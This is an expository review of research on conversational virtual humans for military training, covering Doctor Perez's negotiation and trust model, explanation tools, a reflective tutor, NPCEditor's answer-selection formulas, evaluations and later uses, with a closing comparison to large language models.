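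The advice may well have helped, but the trial cannot show how much. By the second session, people had also met the doctor, heard his objections and learned what he could understand, and Traum and colleagues report no group that tried again without advice. The advice also closely matched the program's formula for trust, so people could have become better at persuading Doctor Perez but not anyone else.

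Conversations were usually coherent, though trainees ran into trouble when they mentioned things outside the doctor's vocabulary. Traum and colleagues point out that the scenario hid some of these failures, because a doctor who is avoiding or attacking can naturally ignore a remark the software failed to understand and complain about his own problems instead.

This strategy made the doctor more convincing but made it harder to judge how well he understood the trainee. If a trainee suggests a new site and the doctor complains about supplies, he may be avoiding the suggestion or the software may have missed it. In MRE, coders could penalise the sergeant for ignoring the lieutenant, but it would be unfair to penalise the doctor for ignoring the captain when his strategy allowed him to do so on purpose. A fair test would need the system's log, which recorded how the program interpreted the trainee's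 words.

In *Building Interactive Virtual Humans for Training Environments*, Kenny, Hartholt and colleagues (2007) report how 30 test subjects rated the system from 1 to 7. The conversation's pace and the naturalness of the interaction averaged about 3, which the researchers call disappointing. Satisfaction, success in simulating a real-life experience, and the trainees' ability to understand the doctor scored 4 or 5. None of the ratings measured how well the doctor understood the trainees. People often failed at first and succeeded on a second or third attempt, which the researchers took as a sign that trainees were learning from their mistakes.

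### Questioning the doctor afterwards

A trainee who failed might not know why, because he saw only the doctor's words and gestures. He might even succeed without noticing a mistake. In live exercises, the Army already dealt with this problem by having the instructors who played the enemy join the after-action review and explain how they had reacted and why. The institute wanted computer-controlled characters to do the same.

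It had first tried this with soldiers in Full Spectrum Command, a training game in which the user commanded an infantry company of about 120. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) named the feature explainable AI (XAI) in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. Explanation systems were older. In the 1970s, the developers of the medical program Mycin had found that doctors would not accept a computer's diagnosis without an explanation.

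Full Spectrum Command logged events such as shots fired and tasks assigned. During the replay, the user could click on a soldier and choose from five questions about his platoon's mission, progress, organisation, casualties and ammunition. The program answered by filling in a sentence template from the log. It could report that a platoon would secure the perimeter before assaulting a building, but not why, because the game stored the order of the steps without the reason for it. The developers also removed questions about smaller units, partly because the answers exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Exposing such errors is a useful function of an explanation system, but the developers chose to hide them from trainees.

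For Doctor Perez, the reasons mattered more than the events. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe how they connected him to a more general version of the tool. It copied the log of each conversation, including changes in the doctor's state, into a database. To turn these records into answers, the team had to add several things:

1. **A copy of his task model.** The team could import most of it automatically, and found some bugs in it along the way.
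2. **Explanations of his mental reasoning.** His reasoning was spread over hundreds of Soar rules, which mixed real reasons with internal bookkeeping. The team covered only the rules about trust, and linked them by hand to English paraphrases such as "the negotiation failed because you lost the trust of the doctor".
3. **The questions.** There were 110, and each needed an abstract form for generating its wording and a database query for finding the answer.
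4. **Sentence templates** for expressing the questions and answers in English.

The trainee could choose a line of the conversation and ask the doctor about his negotiating stance, how that line had affected his trust, or what he needed to run the clinic. Asking what he needed could lead to his concern about neutrality, which he had kept to himself in the negotiation. The trainee could choose from menus of 16 actions and 17 states of the world to ask about.

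These answers went further than those in Full Spectrum Command, but each explanation of trust covered only one step of reasoning. The paraphrases were also separate from the rules they described. Core and colleagues warn that hand-built explanations can become inaccurate if a programmer changes a character's behaviour and forgets to update them.

### The reflective tutor

A trainee with 110 questions to choose from might not ask the useful ones, so the team added an automated tutor. In the sample session, the tutor reviews a failed negotiation much like the one above and asks the trainee to pick a line where he could have done better. He picks the line where the captain admits to the attack, and the tutor tells him to ask the doctor how it contributed to the failure. The doctor's answers show that he no longer trusted the captain and that his solidarity fell at this line because the captain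 had committed himself to an act the doctor opposed. The tutor was meant to teach trainees to be honest but vague, for example by saying that they could not discuss operational plans.

The tutor compared the trainee's questions with a list of ideal ones and stepped in if he missed any. It was supposed to give increasingly specific hints, but nobody had written hints for this example, so it told him to ask question 6. That question appeared on the menu only after he had asked question 5, and the tutor had no information about this restriction.

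In *Reflective Tutoring for Immersive Simulation*, Lane, Core and colleagues describe a tutor that chose its next activity from 12 planning recipes and looked for key words in the trainee's typed answers. A person still had to find the important mistakes in the conversation and put them in order for discussion. The prototype worked with one conversation, in which the team had marked three errors by hand: the captain had skipped the pleasantries, admitted a goal the doctor did not share, and revealed the attack. The captain in the successful conversation also admits that he wants to move the clinic, and Core and colleagues acknowledge that telling the doctor about the move upsets him but also opens the discussion. A tutor for real trainees would have to judge when such an admission would do more good than harm, and the prototype did not yet do this.

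Army instructors who saw the interface found the long list of questions unnatural and awkward. Core and colleagues concluded that the list would probably interfere with learning, and began to consider filtering it or letting trainees type their own questions.

None of the 2006 papers on the tutor and XAI reports a measured learning gain. Core and colleagues cite earlier research in which reflective tutoring improved students' later performance, but those studies tested other tutors. Core's team planned to evaluate its own tutor with the Army Research Institute. In 2007, Kenny and colleagues wrote that no one had yet formally evaluated whether virtual training environments were better than live role-play.

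## What later virtual humans kept and dropped, 2007 to 2026

After SASO-ST, the institute developed two kinds of character. A few kept Doctor Perez's explicit plans, emotions and strategies and used them in harder negotiations. Many more dropped these and chose each reply from a list a writer had prepared. The simpler characters were used in museums, recruiting vans and Army classrooms, while the negotiators remained prototypes.

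### A village elder joins the doctor

*Multi-party, Multi-issue, Multi-strategy Negotiation for Multi-modal Virtual Agents* (Traum, Marsella and colleagues, 2008) extended the negotiation model to more than two parties and more than one proposal. Its test scenario, SASO-EN (for "Extended Negotiations"), put the clinic in an Iraqi village and added the village elder, al-Hassan, as another virtual human.

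In SASO-ST, the captain and the doctor could argue only about whether to move the clinic. SASO-EN gave them three possible sites. The captain wanted the clinic near the US base, but then the village would lose it and the doctor would seem to be taking sides. The doctor and the elder wanted it to stay in the market, which the captain considered unsafe. An old hospital in the centre of the village was nobody's first choice because it needed so much work. Each character had a separate strategy for each site, so the doctor could attack the plan for the base and then bargain over the hospital. Each character also trusted some people more than others.

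Traum and colleagues expanded the strategies from three to seven. Besides avoiding, attacking and negotiating, a character could advocate an option it favoured, look for a topic when nobody had raised one, or end the discussion after an agreement or a refusal.

A character made two estimates to decide whether an unwelcome option was worth negotiating over. The option's expected utility reflected the current problems and the chance that people would keep their promises. Its potential utility assumed that everybody would do their part. The old hospital lacked water, power and medical supplies, so its expected utility was low at first, but its potential utility was higher. If the captain promised generators, the expected utility rose by an amount that depended on how much the character trusted him.

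In one published conversation, the captain proposes the base, and the elder tries to change the subject. When the captain insists, the doctor says "We can't take sides", a concern he kept to himself in the SASO-ST example. The captain then suggests the hospital and promises a well and generators to the elder and medical supplies to the doctor. The elder agrees and starts urging the doctor to accept. When the doctor worries about the state of the building, the elder offers to renovate it.

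The elder could become the captain's ally, with something of his own to offer, or another opponent. In a conversation that fails, the doctor tells the captain that staying in the market would be best, and both the doctor and the elder refuse to move.

In early trials, people succeeded about as often as they had with the previous system at a similar stage of development. Traum and colleagues give no figures, and they point out that a negotiation could fail because of the reasoning, the speech recogniser or the language software. The characters could also barely respond to a bargain that nobody had built into their plans, so a captain who invented a good compromise might get nowhere with it.

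### Choosing an answer from a list

Sergeant Star, a life-size animated soldier, answered questions about the Army at conventions. Artstein, Gandhe and colleagues, in *Semi-formal Evaluation of Conversational Characters*, describe a character with about 200 recorded answers and no component for tracking commitments, goals or the state of the conversation. He ran on NPCEditor, a program that treats conversation as a search problem. Leuski and Traum (2011), in *NPCEditor*, explain how it works:

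1. A writer composes the answers and links sample questions to each one.
2. A speech recogniser turns the visitor's question into text.
3. The program calculates how well the words of the new question match each sample question.
4. From the answers linked to the best matches, it predicts which words a suitable answer would contain.
5. It compares this prediction with every stored answer and ranks the answers by how closely they fit.
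6. If several answers score above a threshold, it plays the one it has used least recently. If none does, it plays a fallback line such as a request to repeat the question.

For the third step, the program gives each word *q* a probability for each sample question *s*:

*p*(*q* | *s*) = λ × (share of the words in *s* that are *q*) + (1 − λ) × (share of the words in all sample questions that are *q*)

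The program tunes λ, a number between 0 and 1, on its training data. Suppose λ is 0.8, and "badges" is one word in five in a sample question but one in a hundred across the whole collection. The probability of "badges" is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.162, for that question, and 0.002 for a question without the word. The program multiplies the probabilities of all the words in the visitor's question. The second term keeps one unexpected word from reducing an otherwise good match to zero.

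The prediction in the fourth step, *P*(*a* | *Q*), is an average of how often each word *a* occurs in the stored answers, giving more weight to answers whose sample questions matched well. The program then calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence between this prediction and each stored answer *A*:

*D* = Σ *P*(*a* | *Q*) × log [*P*(*a* | *Q*) / *P*(*a* | *A*)]

*D* is zero if the two sets of word frequencies are identical and grows the more they differ, so the answer with the smallest *D* ranks first.

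An ordinary text classifier compares a new question with old questions and ignores the wording of the answers. Leuski and Traum tested whether using that wording helped, with 1,261 questions and 60 answers written for an earlier character, Sergeant Blackwell. The first choice of NPCEditor, which uses the answers' wording, was right 62% of the time, compared with 58% for a version that matched questions only with questions and 53% for a standard classifier.

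They also had 20 people ask Sergeant Blackwell 20 questions each. The speech recogniser made about 37 errors for every 100 words, yet raters found the answers about as appropriate as those the program chose from accurate transcripts. Leuski and Traum concluded that recognition errors did no significant harm until the error rate passed 60%. However, their average for each error rate included every question with fewer errors, so the well-recognised questions could have hidden some of the harm to answers for badly recognised ones.

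### What the simpler method gained and lost

The main gain was that characters became easier to author. To create an NPCEditor character, a designer filled a database with questions and answers and pressed a button to train the classifier. A negotiator in SASO-ST needed plans, values for outcomes, and links between words and the things they referred to. Reusing code reduced this work, and Swartout reports that the team built the first version of SASO-ST from the MRE software in about 90 days. But the knowledge inside a character did not transfer, so the sergeant from the Bosnia scenario could not have taken part in the clinic negotiation.

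Answer selection also coped better with speech recognition errors. It could use whichever words the recogniser got right, while the MRE sergeant needed enough of them to fill the slots that identified a task. But the matching formula, in its basic form, ignores word order, so it would treat "send one squad, not two" and "send two squads, not one" as almost identical. This imprecision is a serious problem for orders, though it hardly matters for questions about Army careers.

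Swartout gives "I agree to that" as an example of a remark the simpler method could not handle, because its meaning depends entirely on what people have already said. He contrasts it with the questions student clinicians asked Justina, a virtual teenager with post-traumatic stress disorder. A question about whether she still thinks about her experience means much the same at any point in the interview, so her designers could treat each question and answer almost independently.

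The simpler characters also had much less to explain. NPCEditor could show a designer how it had ranked the answers, but the ranking did not include a motive for what the character said. Trainees could use Doctor Perez's explanation tool to learn why his trust had fallen, because the program had stored the change and its cause. Sergeant Star had no stored values like these, so if somebody asked him why he had said something, he could only play another prepared line.

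In a field test at a convention in October 2007, raters gave 81% of his substantive answers the top score of 5 for coherence, but 80% of his fallback lines, which he used when he had no good answer, scored between 1 and 2. The team rewrote the fallback lines and planned a fixed sequence for them. He would ask the speaker to repeat the question after the first failure, stall after the second, and decline to answer and suggest a new topic after the third.

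An installation problem disabled this sequence at a convention in June 2008, so Sergeant Star used the new lines in random order. The sequence was working by October 2008. The ratings of the fallback lines rose each time, which suggests that both changes helped. But the events differed in other ways, and the raters barely agreed on individual fallback lines. Sergeant Star also talked mainly with trained handlers, who probably steered towards questions he answered well, so a stranger might have done much worse with him.

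*Spoken Dialogue Models for Virtual Humans* (Traum, 2009) presents a design between a question-answerer and a negotiator. Hassan, a character for practising questioning on patrol, can withhold information and bargain over it. When the trainee asks who is collecting a tax at the market, Hassan replies that his family's safety is very important to him. After the trainee promises to protect them, Hassan admits that he collects the tax himself. Simple rules govern his cooperation. For example, friendly talk raises his social bonding score, and he complies if bonding and respect are both high enough.

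These rules kept the idea behind Doctor Perez's trust, that people must earn cooperation, but dropped his detailed planning and emotion. Non-experts built two characters of this type within a few weeks. The stored dialogue acts for one of them, Amani, at first covered only half of what trainees said, and later 80%.

### What the builders said they had learned

Looking back in 2010, Swartout drew four lessons: the importance of story, the value of integrating the parts, the role of emotion, and the need to mix methods. A story made virtual humans feasible by limiting what people were likely to say, and it could also disguise faults. The team made Doctor Perez a foreigner with a thick Spanish accent and grammatical errors so that trainees would forgive his misunderstandings and artificial voice. Like his habit of changing the subject, these traits made failures less jarring but also harder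 to notice.

The lesson about emotion came from Steve, the animated tutor who always stayed neutral. Some students deliberately made mistakes to see if they could provoke him. Swartout concluded that people will attribute emotions to a character whatever its designers intend, so it is better to choose which emotions it shows.

Integrating the parts of a virtual human conflicts somewhat with mixing methods. The MRE sergeant could work out what "What happened here?" referred to because his language rules had access to his emotional state. To mix methods freely, a designer needs parts that work independently and can be replaced without disturbing the rest. The more independent the parts are, the fewer chances they have to use information from one another as the sergeant's did.

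The institute's aims also changed. *Virtual Humans for Learning* (Swartout, Artstein and colleagues, 2013) describes two systems. The Twins were guides at Boston's Museum of Science who tried to interest visitors in science, and SimCoach gave veterans and their families information about depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Neither was meant to train officers to make decisions, as MRE was. Swartout and colleagues argue that virtual humans can make using a computer more like talking to a person, by building rapport for example. A museum guide can succeed by holding visitors' attention, but lieutenants could enjoy MRE without learning to command.

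### Into the classroom

The clearest record of regular training use comes from the Army. Leuski and Traum report that the Army used NPCEditor from 2006 in systems that taught communication and culture-specific conversation. By 2011 it had installed them at 19 sites and used them to train more than 3,000 soldiers. Army staff and contractors, rather than the institute, designed and ran these systems. An independent analysis found that reusing the existing system had saved as much as $30 million in research and development. These figures show that the Army found the technology practical, but they do not measure what the soldiers learned.

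In the Navy's version, the Immersive Naval Officer Training System (INOTS), an officer candidate practised counselling a virtual subordinate about a personal or performance problem while the rest of the class joined the discussion. *Can Role-Play with Virtual Humans Teach Interpersonal Skills?* (Hays, Campbell and colleagues, 2012) describes a cognitive framework for these skills and an immersive exercise. *Interpersonal and Leadership Skills* (Campbell, Hays and colleagues, 2011) describes similar training with virtual humans for new Army officers.

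Campus Technology's *USC Supplies Virtual Humans for Naval Leadership Training* (2011) reports that candidates had previously practised with actors or each other. The institute argued that a virtual sailor performed consistently, could work anywhere without a break, and let instructors compare every exchange. Navy students who feel sleepy have to stand at the back of the class, and Campbell told the magazine that nobody stood up during a recent trial. This suggests that the students were interested, but it is little evidence of whether they became better counsellors.

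A later experiment in health care shows why interest and skill should be measured separately. *Virtual Agent-Based Communication Skills Training to Facilitate Health Persuasion Among Peers* (2024) compares several versions of a web course for volunteers who counsel other people about vaccination. One animated character teaches and another plays the person to be persuaded. Participants were significantly more satisfied when they could interact with the characters than when they only watched. But every version, including the one people only watched, produced counsellors who scored adequately on a standard measure of competence.

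The course resembles SASO-ST in giving trainees a virtual person to persuade, but it came from outside the institute, and the resemblance does not establish descent. The evidence is better for INOTS, which the Natural Language Dialogue group's *NPCEditor* page lists among the projects connected with the program, along with Sergeant Star and New Dimensions in Testimony. INOTS therefore shares software with the question-answering characters. SASO-EN directly succeeded SASO-ST and kept its clinic scenario, Doctor Perez and much of its negotiation model.

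### Reusable parts and the case for explicit models

The institute also packaged its software for others to use. By 2009, NPCEditor was part of the Virtual Human Toolkit, which was free for academic research. *Creating Virtual Worlds With the Virtual Human Toolkit* (Hartholt and Mozgai, 2023) describes a collection of modules that exchange messages in a common format, so developers can combine them without rebuilding a whole character. Hartholt and Mozgai were integrating the toolkit with RIDE, a platform for building simulations with commercial game engines.

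The combined system could use Amazon, Microsoft and Google services for tasks such as recognising speech, interpreting language and producing a voice. In one demonstration, developers compared the three companies' question-answering services side by side. RIDE itself handled lip movements, facial expressions and gestures. Subject experts could write conversations in a visual editor. For movement and combat, designers could script characters with state machines or behaviour trees, which specify in advance what a character does in each situation, whereas MRE's sergeant had made his own plans.

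Large language models weaken the practical case for hand-built dialogue software. They can interpret remarks that no author foresaw, take account of what was said earlier, and compose new replies. A designer can therefore use one to replace the parser, the sentence templates and much of the dialogue management, components that took MRE's builders years of work. Hand-built models of people also made errors. Doctor Perez, for example, lost trust in a captain who gave him an accurate warning.

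The argument for keeping some explicit models is based on what trainers need. In SASO-ST, a trainer could set the doctor's initial level of trust, watch it change, and let the trainee ask why it had fallen. A language model can produce a plausible explanation when asked, but that explanation may not describe what caused its earlier reply. Fluent conversation also does not ensure that two trainees who make the same mistake will face the same consequence.

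A designer could combine the approaches by using a language model to interpret the captain's words and phrase the doctor's replies, while a separate program tracks trust, offers and commitments. The replies would have to match that record. If the program recorded that the doctor no longer trusted the captain but the language model had him cheerfully agree to move, the trainee would learn that losing trust did not matter.
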